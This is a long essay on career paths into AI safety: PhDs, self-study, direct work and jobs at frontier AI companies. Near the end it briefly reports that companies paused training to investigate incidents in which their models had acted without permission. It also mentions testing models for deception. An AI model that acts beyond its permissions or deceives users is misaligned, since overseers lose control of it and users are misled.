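The work can also be miserable. In a 2018 survey of graduate students, 41% scored as having moderate to severe anxiety and 39% as having moderate to severe depression, compared with 6% of the general public for each. The survey was voluntary and online, so unhappy students may have been more likely to answer it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may do no better.

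#### What is left if it goes wrong

Machine learning offers better fallback careers than most subjects. *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier 80,000 Hours profile, lists AI policy, applied AI and earning to give. Students in other subjects take a bigger risk by pursuing academia. 80,000 Hours reports that 70% of statistics PhDs can get research positions but only about 40% of psychology PhDs, and that fewer than a quarter of students admitted to top-ten philosophy programmes get a permanent academic job. It therefore favours quantitative subjects, since a mathematician can move into economics or machine learning far more easily than an economist can into mathematics.

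80,000 Hours has changed its mind about leaving a PhD early. In 2017, *Machine Learning PhDs* warned that people who drop out lose most of the value of the degree. The later profile describes dropping out as relatively easy if AI arrives sooner than expected. How much a student loses by leaving depends on what they wanted from the PhD. Someone who needs the title, to become a professor for example, gets little from three years of a five-year programme, but someone who came for research taste keeps what they have learned, along with their papers and contacts.

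#### Bilal Chughtai

80,000 Hours' main example of someone who skipped the degree is Bilal Chughtai. He did well in mathematics as an undergraduate and started a cosmology PhD, partly because he didn't know what else to do, but left after a week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side and did a series of fellowships. He then got a job at Google DeepMind working with Neel Nanda on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. 80,000 Hours says this took less time than the PhD would have.

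The case is good evidence against finishing a PhD in the wrong subject, but much weaker evidence against a PhD in the right one, since Chughtai later applied to doctoral programmes in machine learning. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024 that appears to be his, urges people who have just finished a safety fellowship to apply too. Applying costs about $80 a programme and takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, and it gives people without firm plans a fallback in a very competitive job market. A funded PhD also offers about as much freedom as independent research, with more stability. The writer had several good offers and was still unsure whether to accept one.

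Chughtai was also unusually well placed to succeed without the degree, because he was good enough at mathematics to be offered a PhD place. Career guides rarely feature people who quit a doctorate, taught themselves machine learning and didn't get hired.

#### Whether to start one now

80,000 Hours thinks the choice to do a PhD doesn't depend much on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will transform the world). Its reasons are that personal fit matters more than a few years' delay, nobody knows the timing well, and students can do useful safety research during the PhD. Its former adviser Lawsen (2023) makes the same case with some caveats in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. One is that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current systems, which are harder to study at a university. Lawsen also thinks it looks like a mistake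 to start a PhD before checking whether one could go straight into the work.

Gleave gives timelines more weight. Becoming a research lead typically takes around five years, so Gleave considers the route unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI is ten years away, a new lead would still have about five years to contribute. Gleave's version is easier to defend for people who mainly want to lead research, since most of their contribution comes after their training. 80,000 Hours' version fits people whose doctoral research would itself be safety work.

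In a talk at MIT, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025), who works at Anthropic, argued that researchers should plan their careers around very fast AI progress. He said that in San Francisco's AI circles a "really long" timeline meant about a decade, and he expected models to start solving open mathematical problems within about six months. When he gave a version of the talk at Stanford in June 2026, he could point to models that had solved some of Paul Erdős's problems. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports his warning that a new model might surpass two years of somebody's research with a single prompt. He doubted that the usual sequence of PhD, postdoc and tenure was still a safe choice, but he recommended entering AI safety, interpretability and governance. His argument therefore counts against the academic timetable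 more than against studying safety at a university.

Phillip Isola, who runs a lab at MIT, thinks this is one of the most exciting times to start a PhD. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) responds to the fear that next year's AI will do the work better by noting that this AI may depend on what people do this year. Isola also expects people to need almost as long as before to acquire expertise, and thinks there will be demand for humans who deeply understand AI systems even if those systems become smarter than humans. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, similarly expects governments and companies to prize trustworthy people who can keep up with AI systems and direct them.

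Isola tells students who worry about planning five years ahead that researchers can change direction whenever the frontier moves. That is true for a student with a relaxed supervisor and their own funding, but the former student in Germany points out that professors hire some doctoral students for one specific project, and those students would be stuck with it.

Academics also have limited access to computing power. They can do good interpretability work on small models, build benchmarks and probe released models for weaknesses, but the former student regularly gave up ideas for lack of computing power. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, thinks that in areas that depend on scale, such as video generation, three or four years as a research engineer often give more relevant experience than a four-year PhD.

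Most of these writers could agree on a plan in which a student applies for safety jobs, fellowships and PhDs in the same winter, takes a good direct job if one comes, and otherwise starts a PhD with a supervisor whose students recommend them. The former student in Germany adds that taking a PhD place may do more good than it seems to. If a candidate turns down a job at a safety organisation, it will probably go to someone else who cares about safety, but a university may well give a PhD place they turn down to someone who doesn't.

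### Three to twelve months of intensive study

A shorter option is to spend a few months learning one thing well. According to 80,000 Hours, employers must value the skill and be able to verify it, and the learner needs an environment in which to improve quickly. This could be through a data science bootcamp, an online course in AI governance or studying with a friend, as Daniel Ziegler did before he joined OpenAI.

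Replicating published machine learning papers meets both conditions unusually well. Learners get fast feedback because they know what result the program should produce. If the paper reports 92% accuracy and their program reaches 61%, they can start looking for the error immediately. They can then post the code online for employers to read. A learner who writes an original paper gets neither benefit, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and reviewers may take months.

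Some employers have said roughly how much skill is enough. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is under two months of full-time work, or about seven months at ten hours a week. A hiring manager at Anthropic set a similar test of writing a complex new feature or fixing a very serious bug in a major machine learning library within a few weeks.

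80,000 Hours reported both tests several years ago, and they may be out of date. A working replication was strong evidence of skill when the candidate had to write every line. Sohl-Dickstein now has Claude write code for him every day, and applicants can do the same, so employers have more reason to ask candidates to explain their choices in person.

The method also works outside engineering. Jeffrey Ding noticed that many people wanted to know what was happening with AI in China and few knew much about it. He began translating Chinese articles for a newsletter, which grew to 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor of political science and has testified to the US Senate. He could start without being hired, and readers could judge his work for themselves.

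Many people struggle to study alone, with little structure and nobody to correct them. 80,000 Hours recommends getting advice, possibly from the organisation one hopes to join, on which paper to replicate before spending more than about 100 hours on it. Replicating a paper, even well, is practice at carrying out someone else's idea, so it prepares people to be contributors but does much less to develop their research taste.

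The financial risk is small compared with that of a PhD. Someone who spends $4,000 a month uses $24,000 of savings during six months of study. If the attempt fails, they have lost half a year and can go back to their old work.

### Guessing what will be scarce

The approach depends on predicting what a field will need when the training ends. Someone who applies for an American PhD this winter would start in autumn 2027 and, at the median pace, finish in 2033. Asking people a few steps ahead helps only partly with that prediction, since they know best what was scarce when they were applying.

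80,000 Hours has a mixed record at such predictions, and has been better at picking problems than first jobs. In 2017 it recommended machine learning PhDs but worried that the field might fill up, because 700 people had enrolled in MIT's introductory course. Students who took the advice would have finished around 2023, when companies were competing fiercely for their skills. In *I'm publishing a book*, Todd also points out that the 2017 guide steered readers towards AI risk and pandemic prevention, and that people who followed it now hold leading positions in those fields. But the guide also recommended consulting, advice Todd withdrew two years later.

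In 2019, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that 80,000 Hours had told people to build career capital for the long term, then to seek immediate impact or very specific skills, and now seemed to be drifting back. They asked how anyone could prepare for the next decade's shortages when the advisers kept changing their minds about the current ones. They also worried about people who trained for years for a role, such as running operations at a charity, and then found that hundreds of others had done the same.

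Defenders replied that the advice had changed less than it seemed, and that a field filling up with good people is good for work on the problem. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who trained for the job and can't get it. The 2024 correction gives the critics some further support, because 80,000 Hours was again telling readers they had taken its previous advice too far.

This problem is smallest for short training. Someone who starts a six-month course now only has to guess what employers will want next summer, and can guess again after that. For longer training, choosing a broad quantitative subject, as 80,000 Hours favors, offers some protection, because a statistics student who guesses wrong about what AI safety will need in 2033 will still have a broadly useful skill.

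## Direct work immediately

The third camp recommends getting a job in a field to find out what it will need, rather than trying to guess. Someone who starts work in AI safety now will soon see which skills they lack, and can do some good while learning them.

### The job as training

According to 80,000 Hours, people in useful jobs mostly learn what they lack by failing at something. A new hire who organises a policy workshop that no officials attend learns that they need contacts in government, something a general management course might never have taught them. People in these jobs also work with others who share their aim. Even Ngo, who advised most people to start elsewhere, granted in *The career and the community* that people who join the movement's organisations can concentrate on the skills that matter most for doing good.

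Todd believes that founding 80,000 Hours gave him more career capital than investing would have, because of how much he learned and achieved at the nonprofit and the interesting people he met. He had not heard of career capital at the time, and he thinks that knowing about it might have misled him, because he would probably have concluded that investing was better. His case suggests that people can easily count a salary and a famous name but tend to underrate experience. It is weaker evidence about ordinary junior jobs, since a founder gets responsibility that a new research assistant does not.

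Sneha Revanur started even younger. In high school she read a 2016 ProPublica investigation into biased software in the criminal justice system. She later organised other students to campaign against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have let similar software help decide who got bail. After voters rejected it, she turned the network into Encode, a youth movement on AI policy that later sponsored SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI models. She didn't need an employer's permission for any of this, but 80,000 Hours advises people who follow her example to pick whatever could achieve the most over three to five years, because few projects succeed in their first year.

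Newcomers also get responsibility early in a young field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, an increase of about 3,000%, or roughly 50% a year. If that growth continued, the field would more than triple in three years, and over two-thirds of the people in it would have joined after someone who started today. Many senior staff at AI safety organisations began in fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field and running programmes and events for them.

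Fast growth leaves few experienced people to learn from. An older 80,000 Hours article, *Working at effective altruist organisations*, weighed less mentoring against more responsibility and stronger motivation, and favoured jobs at these organisations. Its author worked at one and admitted the bias.

### Whether to focus on career capital at all

Adekoya, Tan and B. questioned the common belief that young effective altruists should concentrate on career capital. One difficulty is that career capital has no unit. Money buys nearly anything, but a particular mix of skills and contacts opens only certain jobs, each with some probability. To choose between a job that builds more career capital and one that does more good now, a person has to know how much future good the extra career capital will produce, and nobody can estimate that precisely. Adekoya and colleagues therefore suggest comparing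 specific jobs instead of asking which type is better in general. The difference between the two types may be smaller than it looks, because people can build some career capital on the side with little effort. A student can choose a useful thesis topic, and someone with a company job can volunteer.

They also doubted that people always achieve little early in their careers. Earnings may rise with age partly because of hierarchy, and physicists who won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2008 did the winning research at an average age of 37. But 37 is about fifteen years after most people graduate, so this is a better argument against waiting until 50 than against preparing at all.

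In a 2020 survey, about twice as many effective altruists prioritized career capital as prioritized immediate impact. Todd guessed that the effective altruism movement was using only 1–2% of the value of its members' labour, which might be a reason for more of them to start now. He thought young people with great opportunities to build career capital should still take them. Adekoya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and treated career capital as one consideration among several.

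### The three-month plan

In 2026, an 80,000 Hours adviser who had spoken to hundreds of people about working on AI risk published a plan for moving into the field. The adviser thought efficient, driven people from many backgrounds could make the move within three months.

The plan begins with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening. By the end, a newcomer should be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and seem to understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. For most jobs, it is enough to know what a transformer is (the design behind today's language models) and why it matters, but not how to build one. Applicants need opinions, even tentative ones, about how fast AI will progress, which problems are most pressing and which organisations have a convincing approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to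 stop the development of superhuman AI, may want different answers than the Washington think tank CSET does. The adviser suggests reading for half an hour a day, which would take about seven weeks, so the remaining steps have to overlap with the reading.

Newcomers should next test their fit for the work in ways that take little time. They should read job advertisements, even for jobs they couldn't yet get, and see which skills come up. They can then try some of the work over a weekend or a few evenings, perhaps by taking a free technical course, writing a blog post about a think tank's report or hosting an event.

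Lawsen, the former 80,000 Hours adviser, thinks many people test themselves too gently to learn anything. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that somebody who reads for a couple of hours a week will be in the same position six months later. He liked the idea of spending ten hours over a weekend summarising part of a field and sending the summary to people who know the subject. He thinks a test is hard enough only if a person can say what result would make them give up.

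At the same time, the newcomer applies for fellowships and jobs. The adviser suggests putting about a quarter of the effort into dream jobs and half into the main target. The rest can go to safer jobs outside AI safety where a year's work would build a particular skill. Generalists will find fewer fellowships, so they should apply directly for operations jobs or start side projects.

The plan also includes talking to people in the field, because half an hour with one of them may teach more than a month of private study, and doing projects in public, where employers can see them. 80,000 Hours hired Luca through a public project. He had noticed that AI safety lacked a career platform and built one, and somebody recommended him when 80,000 Hours was improving its own job board. He still had to pass a multi-stage assessment.

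These are sensible steps, but there is little evidence for the three-month figure. The adviser reports that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed the steps, but judging the plan would also require knowing how many people followed it and didn't find work. The adviser also concedes that someone with little relevant experience may first need a year in an intermediate job, such as software engineering, communications or work for a member of Congress. For that person, the plan takes well over a year and differs little from the second camp's advice.

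### How two people got in

Lucie Philippon finished a software engineering degree in summer 2023, left an engineering job and expected to need a few years to get useful work in AI safety, but it took three months. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* describes the search in unusual detail.

Philippon applied for every fellowship and entry-level job that looked reachable while volunteering for odd jobs at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. In December its director heard from Nicolas Miailhe, who needed someone to run an AI policy event. Philippon had already seen the advertisement and ignored it because it was for an internship and required event-planning experience. The director got in touch personally, and Miailhe later said this recommendation was the main reason he accepted the application.

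Philippon also ranks the other causes. Two years in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities had made the volunteering possible, and Philippon's flatmates included two people who worked on AI safety. Miailhe urgently needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety, and there may have been nobody else. Savings and unemployment benefits let Philippon accept low pay. So the three months came after about two years of unpaid preparation, part of it alongside a degree.

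The job lasted from January 2024 to February 2025 and included a two-day seminar for policymakers from around the Pacific and an event beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Philippon became good at planning events and much better at managing a difficult project alone. But it was the hardest job Philippon had ever done, and there was little supervision. Philippon advises accepting such a post only if it comes with a fixed amount of mentoring each week. Afterwards Philippon took a break and went to the San Francisco Bay Area to look for another project.

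A second newcomer to this kind of work had already done technical research in AI safety and machine learning, and planned to continue. In 2024 they nearly turned down a post as co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which required moving across an ocean. They accepted, intending to return to research after a year, perhaps through a PhD, but found that they preferred running projects and managing people. A year later they were in charge of hiring, staff, programmes and events at an AI safety organisation with a budget in the millions. They think the move was at least ten times as good as what they would otherwise have done.

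This is a good example of how a job can test fit, because a researcher could not have learned from reading that they preferred management. A research background is valuable in fieldbuilding and few applicants have one, so the example is not evidence that outsiders can easily get such jobs.

Both people recommend jobs outside research, and some evidence supports this. 80,000 Hours reports that one policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in a single round, while the organisation behind it heard from only a few qualified people when it was hiring someone to help run the programme. Two fieldbuilding organisations estimated that fellowships would train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other work. However, a job with few qualified applicants may still have many applicants. Readers of the Cambridge story asked how competitive the other jobs were,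 and one suspected that they might be just as hard to get, since more people can apply.

Other published cases took longer. In *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition*, a former school principal from Abu Dhabi reached a full-time AI safety job in about a year. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes someone late in their career who looked at 73 openings in the first four months of 2025 and applied for 27. They did seven work tests and eight interviews, and received 50 rejections before becoming operations director at MATS, a research fellowship, that June.

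All four people wrote after they had succeeded, as people usually do, but Marais (2026) wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* partway through. Marais, a freelance web designer, followed career advice carefully and treated paid work like a side project for six months, redesigning one AI safety organisation's website and another's events page for free. By June there were promising leads but no paid contract. Volunteering had led Philippon to a job, so Marais may have needed more time or a better-connected director. But Marais had also heard of people taking advantage of volunteers, who care about the cause, need unpaid work to get paid work, and feel they ought to make sacrifices.

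Accounts from people who gave up are rarer still. One of them, *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), advises employers to begin with short applications and save long questionnaires for later stages, because a programme that rejects 90% of applicants in the first round otherwise wastes most people's time.

### Waiting for a job that doesn't come

In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, written in late 2020, a mathematics graduate looks back on the almost three years between leaving university and starting what they call a real job. They had discovered effective altruism in 2012 and spent much of their degree building the movement and helping to give away money. They stopped trying for good grades, dropped their political work and neglected programming. Both their internships were unpaid and at effective altruist organisations. They assumed one of these organisations would employ them after the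 degree.

In 2018 they applied for about seven jobs, all in that small world. They reached the last stage four times but got no job. Open Philanthropy, the large funder, offered a three-month trial but could not provide a visa. They then worked part-time for a researcher on a grant, with no path to a secure job. They were unemployed or underemployed for over two years, and often so unhappy that they cried every week. In January 2020 they became a data analyst in the British civil service. They felt better almost immediately, and by November they had been promoted.

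The graduate regrets applying for only seven jobs as much as not building broad career capital, which is the lesson people would often draw. Another applicant with similar aims applied for about 23 such roles before getting two offers. The graduate's story shows the danger of preparing for only one kind of employer and of treating volunteering as professional experience. It doesn't show that direct work is poor training, because they had hardly done any as a paid employee. The graduate also points out that the movement's advice to take risks suited talented, well-credentialed people without responsibilities, while they had dependants and no strong credentials.

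Applying more widely takes a lot of time. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes how someone who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students applied for 20 positions and got none. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the writer guessed that searching for jobs and checking visa rules had taken about as long again. The application to one research programme took 50 hours. Employers paid for some of the time in only four of the 20 cases. A commenter who found a post had spent about 100 hours on applications the year before, and credited savings of more than $10,000 and parents who could take them back in.

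Those figures come from effective altruist organisations in general, before AI safety grew to its present size. *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests that growth hasn't made hiring quick. It is based on interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 eventually couldn't sustain the effort, and three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't. Most of the 18 had volunteered after reading an earlier article on hiring problems, which may have attracted frustrated people. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had got jobs from those still looking. Even so, three months may not be enough for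 a professional with fifteen years' experience.

### Feeling obliged to start now

Lawsen objects to the motive behind some direct work. He often met people who thought AI was coming soon, concluded that they had to help immediately, and chose work that did little good and taught them little. He worries about new graduates who do independent research, because they often work alone with hardly any feedback and end up with little to show an employer. He also worries about promising researchers who take organisational work they dislike. A common case is a student who has published papers and could get much better at AI, but spends their energy running a student group they find a nightmare.

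He compares this to winning a million pounds and planning to give away a thousand a year. It would be silly to try to do the most good with the first thousand if spending it on research would improve how the rest gets used. Similarly, an internship that does no good this summer may be the better choice if it makes someone more useful for decades.

Lawsen objects to inferior substitutes, not to direct work itself. If a person wants to be a research engineer and a safety team they respect offers them a job, he says they should take it, because doing the job is good preparation for doing it later. By that standard, Philippon's job was a reasonable choice. The Cambridge post was riskier, since a researcher was leaving research for organisational work they had doubts about. It turned out well because they enjoyed it. Somebody who still hates the work after a few months should probably heed Lawsen's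 warning.

### Changing direction later

Direct work may count for less outside the field, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is a particular problem for fieldbuilders. People elsewhere understand a job in a senator's office, but few know what organising an AI policy fellowship involves. Fieldbuilders also tend to gain broad but fairly shallow knowledge, and may have little published work. It is easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the other way. But 80,000 Hours says that fieldbuilders can advance quickly and get to know many people, and that automation is less likely to devalue their social and entrepreneurial skills.

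The objection is much weaker for a research engineer, whose programming skills any technology company can use. It is strongest for someone who runs events at a tiny nonprofit and later needs a job in another sector. There are no figures on how such people do. Future employers will also recognise direct work done in government or at a university. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a 2019 response to the disappointed applicants by a contractor for 80,000 Hours, argued that most people's best careers lay outside explicitly effective altruist organisations.

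Anyone trying the direct route needs a backup plan, but advisers have been better at recommending one than describing it. One critic of 80,000 Hours observed that the careers it recommended most were so competitive that most readers would end up in their backup. The 80,000 Hours planning tool suggested a "Plan Z" such as moving in with parents, working in a deli, sleeping on a friend's sofa or tutoring. The critic replied that many people don't have parents or friends who can house them, and that the deli might not hire them. 80,000 Hours answered that such plans depend on a person's circumstances, which is true but gives little guidance to someone with two months' savings.

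Lawsen advises people who don't feel secure to sort out their Plan Z before trying anything ambitious. As a rough guide, he suggests that someone who has reached the last stage for several jobs should keep applying, but that after about 20 applications for jobs they had a decent chance of getting, with little progress in any, it may be time to stop trying to move for now. The number varies by field. If the mathematics graduate had kept a quarter of their applications for ordinary jobs, as the 2026 plan suggests, they might have found the civil service post much sooner, as it was an entry-level job that required no experience.

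## Machine learning jobs outside safety teams

People who can program have a better backup plan than most, because ordinary machine learning jobs pay well and may teach skills that safety teams need. Advisers and critics often discuss these jobs together, but the work varies a lot. It includes:

- applying existing models, for example at a start-up that uses a model from OpenAI to draft discharge letters for hospitals
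- general engineering, such as running a bank's fraud-detection system or looking after a frontier AI company's servers
- pushing capabilities forward, for example by working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

Frontier AI companies employ people to do all of these, so two engineers at Anthropic may learn very different things.

### What companies teach

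Someone who replicates a machine learning paper at home usually works on a fairly small program they wrote themselves. A large company's codebase may contain millions of lines written by hundreds of people, many of whom have left. A new engineer has to find the relevant code, change it without breaking another team's work and persuade a reviewer to accept the change, all of which is hard to practise alone.

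In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said candidates for AI safety jobs often lacked experience of navigating large codebases, understanding existing infrastructure quickly and coordinating with other teams. They also wanted people who could write code for different time horizons. A script that will run once can be rough, but a system that colleagues will use for three years needs tests and documentation.

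Training at scale is even harder to learn elsewhere, because few people outside large companies have enough chips. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a student with one chip may never see a failure, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every four hours. If the program had to start over each time, a two-month training run would never finish. Engineers therefore save the model's state regularly and arrange the work so that spare chips can take over. They also have to notice subtler problems, such as a corrupted batch of data, before the run wastes millions of dollars.

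Small companies are often better places to learn to work quickly, since staff do whatever needs doing and soon see the results. 80,000 Hours particularly recommends start-ups that apply existing AI to important problems, because it expects applying AI to be one of the most useful skills of the next decade. It thinks small nonprofits are more likely to be dysfunctional than small companies, since a nonprofit can survive by telling donors a good story while a company has to earn revenue. The hundredth employee of Dropbox made $10 million, but most start-up employees will make far less.

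An engineer who applies existing models also learns how they fail. At a start-up that uses a model to draft hospital discharge letters, an engineer might measure how often the model invents a dose and check whether fixing that makes it leave out allergies. This resembles the evaluation work that safety organisations do, though a test for wrong doses is much easier to design than a test for deception. The engineer learns little about training, because another company trains the model.

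The way engineers learn is also changing. Senior engineers reviewing AI-written code can spot a bad design and correct it, but MATS Research heard that juniors often accept what the AI produces and build tangled systems that somebody has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste and good judgement who can direct AI systems. These are predictions, and MATS Research has not formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 held up. They are still a good reason to choose a first job for the engineers who will review one's code, because two years of accepting whatever an AI writes may teach very little.

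### Putting safety measures into production

The interviews also identified a kind of safety work that people outside frontier AI companies can hardly prepare for. After researchers at these companies test new safety ideas, people in separate jobs build the successful ones into the models that customers use.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model refuse more requests for help with biological weapons. The engineer who puts the method into production has to make sure the model still answers biology students, follows instructions, writes working code and gets its facts right. A change that improves safety but makes the model noticeably worse at programming may never reach customers.

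MATS Research concluded that nobody can study this work outside the frontier companies. The work also requires senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. That puts fellowship graduates at a disadvantage, though a company may consider them for safety research if they have specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the mission.

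This finding is more credible because it is awkward for MATS Research, whose business is training fellows. But it rests on impressions from interviews, not a count of who got the jobs. Some large organisations also said headcount rules kept them from growing when they had the capacity to. If internal transfers get around such rules, companies may be choosing their own engineers partly because they are easier to appoint.

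The right first job depends on which safety job someone wants. Someone who wants to do research has little reason to spend years on production systems, and a fellowship or a good PhD will probably help more. Someone who wants to put safety measures into production should look for general engineering work on a large system, under experienced colleagues, and expect to stay for several years. They will eventually have to join a frontier company, probably on an ordinary engineering team, and then try to transfer to a safety team.

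A graduate who starts work in 2027 and needs four years of experience will be ready in 2031, when senior judgement should be worth more than it is now. But if companies hire fewer juniors in the meantime, fewer people will get that experience.

Contributing to open-source software is a partial substitute for a machine learning job. MATS Research suggests that fellowships give people access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they could submit changes for review. Newcomers can do something similar without a fellowship by fixing bugs in a major machine learning library, which the Anthropic hiring manager also proposed as a test. But they won't learn how a company weighs safety against everything else customers want.

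### Whether the skills carry over

If companies staff production safety from their own engineering teams, ordinary engineering skills must transfer to at least that kind of safety work. This staffing practice is the best available evidence because it is what employers regularly do. But it only covers moves within a company, where managers already know the engineers, who already know the code.

Published cases of people moving into safety work from ordinary jobs are rare. Bilal Chughtai had a programming job before he reached Google DeepMind, but it is impossible to tell how much it helped compared with his fellowships or his mathematical ability. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford and joined OpenAI's safety team after his six weeks of study, so an ordinary job isn't always necessary.

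The better-known moves out of frontier companies mostly involve people who were already working on safety or policy. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for staff of these companies, mentions Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Their careers are good evidence that inside knowledge of a frontier company is valuable to governments and nonprofits, but they are little evidence of how useful a few years of product engineering there would be.

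Experience alone may therefore not be enough to prepare an engineer for safety work. A person who spends two years on a recommendation system at a shopping company will have learned to handle large systems and work with a team, but perhaps nothing about why a language model might deceive its users. An engineer can find out what is missing with little effort by applying for safety jobs during the first year.

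### Whether to join a frontier AI company

Jobs at frontier AI companies offer the most relevant technical experience but also raise the most serious objections, and 80,000 Hours has become more cautious about them. Its 2023 career review called work at a leading AI company one of the best and most robust ways to gain career capital specific to AI, but warned that some jobs could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid certain roles. 80,000 Hours revised the article in May 2024 because events over the past year had made it more worried. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summed up the new view as "it's complicated", since the answer depended on the role and the company.

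The 2026 career guide still lists advantages of these jobs. Staff learn how the latest systems work, can do projects that require access to them, and are well paid by companies that are growing rapidly. But the guide warns that the work may accelerate the risks, and that a person may not share their team's aims. Among for-profit employers, it favours start-ups that use existing AI over those that push the technical frontier.

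In 2024, 80,000 Hours argued for working at frontier companies partly because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. That supports taking a job doing such work, but an engineer who joins a pretraining team for the experience needs a different justification, because the job could do harm immediately, while its benefit depends on the engineer later moving on to something useful.

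#### The objection that the work speeds up the danger

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer to whether someone should work at a frontier company is always "No". It argues that the companies' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* applies the same objection to safety teams. It argues that methods for inspecting and aligning a model also make it easier to sell, and that a researcher who discovers a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of developing it. It also argues that safety researchers are unlikely to keep up while other engineers make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world.

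How much one engineer speeds up capabilities progress depends on who would otherwise have had the job. Suppose a capabilities team has 200 equally productive members, and the newest is 10% more productive than the runner-up would have been. The team works 0.05% faster, which brings two years of progress forward by about nine hours. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, hiring the engineer brings that progress forward by nearly four days. Both figures assume that a team's output grows in proportion to its size, and somebody who discovers a much better training method could have a far larger effect.

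Halberstadt (2026) uses the same idea in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* to defend safety jobs at these companies. Halberstadt argues that if someone who worries about extinction turns one down, an equally talented person who doesn't worry will take it, and the company won't slow down at all. The argument is stronger for safety jobs than for capabilities jobs. On a safety team, a person's concerns may lead them to choose more useful research, but on a pretraining team they have much less room to act on those concerns.

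The argument also treats each decision separately. If several hundred capable people refused to apply, or left together, the companies might run short of equally good replacements.

#### The objection that the job changes the worker

A person may join a company for two years to learn, then stay because they have come to share the views of the people around them. Equity gives them a financial interest in the company's success, and loyalty to colleagues makes it harder to criticise what the team is building. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, thinks that dozens of people there work on capabilities because they believe it is good for the world to have Anthropic at the frontier. They may be right, but people in their position have strong motives to believe this whether or not it is true.

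Frontier companies can influence people in AI safety before hiring them. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that the field puts too much effort into getting along with these companies and too little into holding them to account. According to Douglas, junior researchers are cautious about criticising companies they might want to join, and people compete for fellowship mentors who work there. Douglas had also heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a job at a frontier company. This is one person's impression, but it fits a job market where so much depends on who will vouch for a candidate.

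### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies doing pretraining research, the kind of work that the critics object to.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that this was two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, adds that Coxon considered Anthropic's safety work sincere. His account is therefore better evidence of the pressure on staff than of any particular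 failure.

Several people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

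Their bosses were sympathetic too. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting training. So the people who left and the people who stayed largely agree that AI might kill everyone, but differ over whether a careful person can do more about it from inside an AI company.

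There is some evidence that they can. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. The staff had some influence on the companies, but not enough to stop the race, since OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

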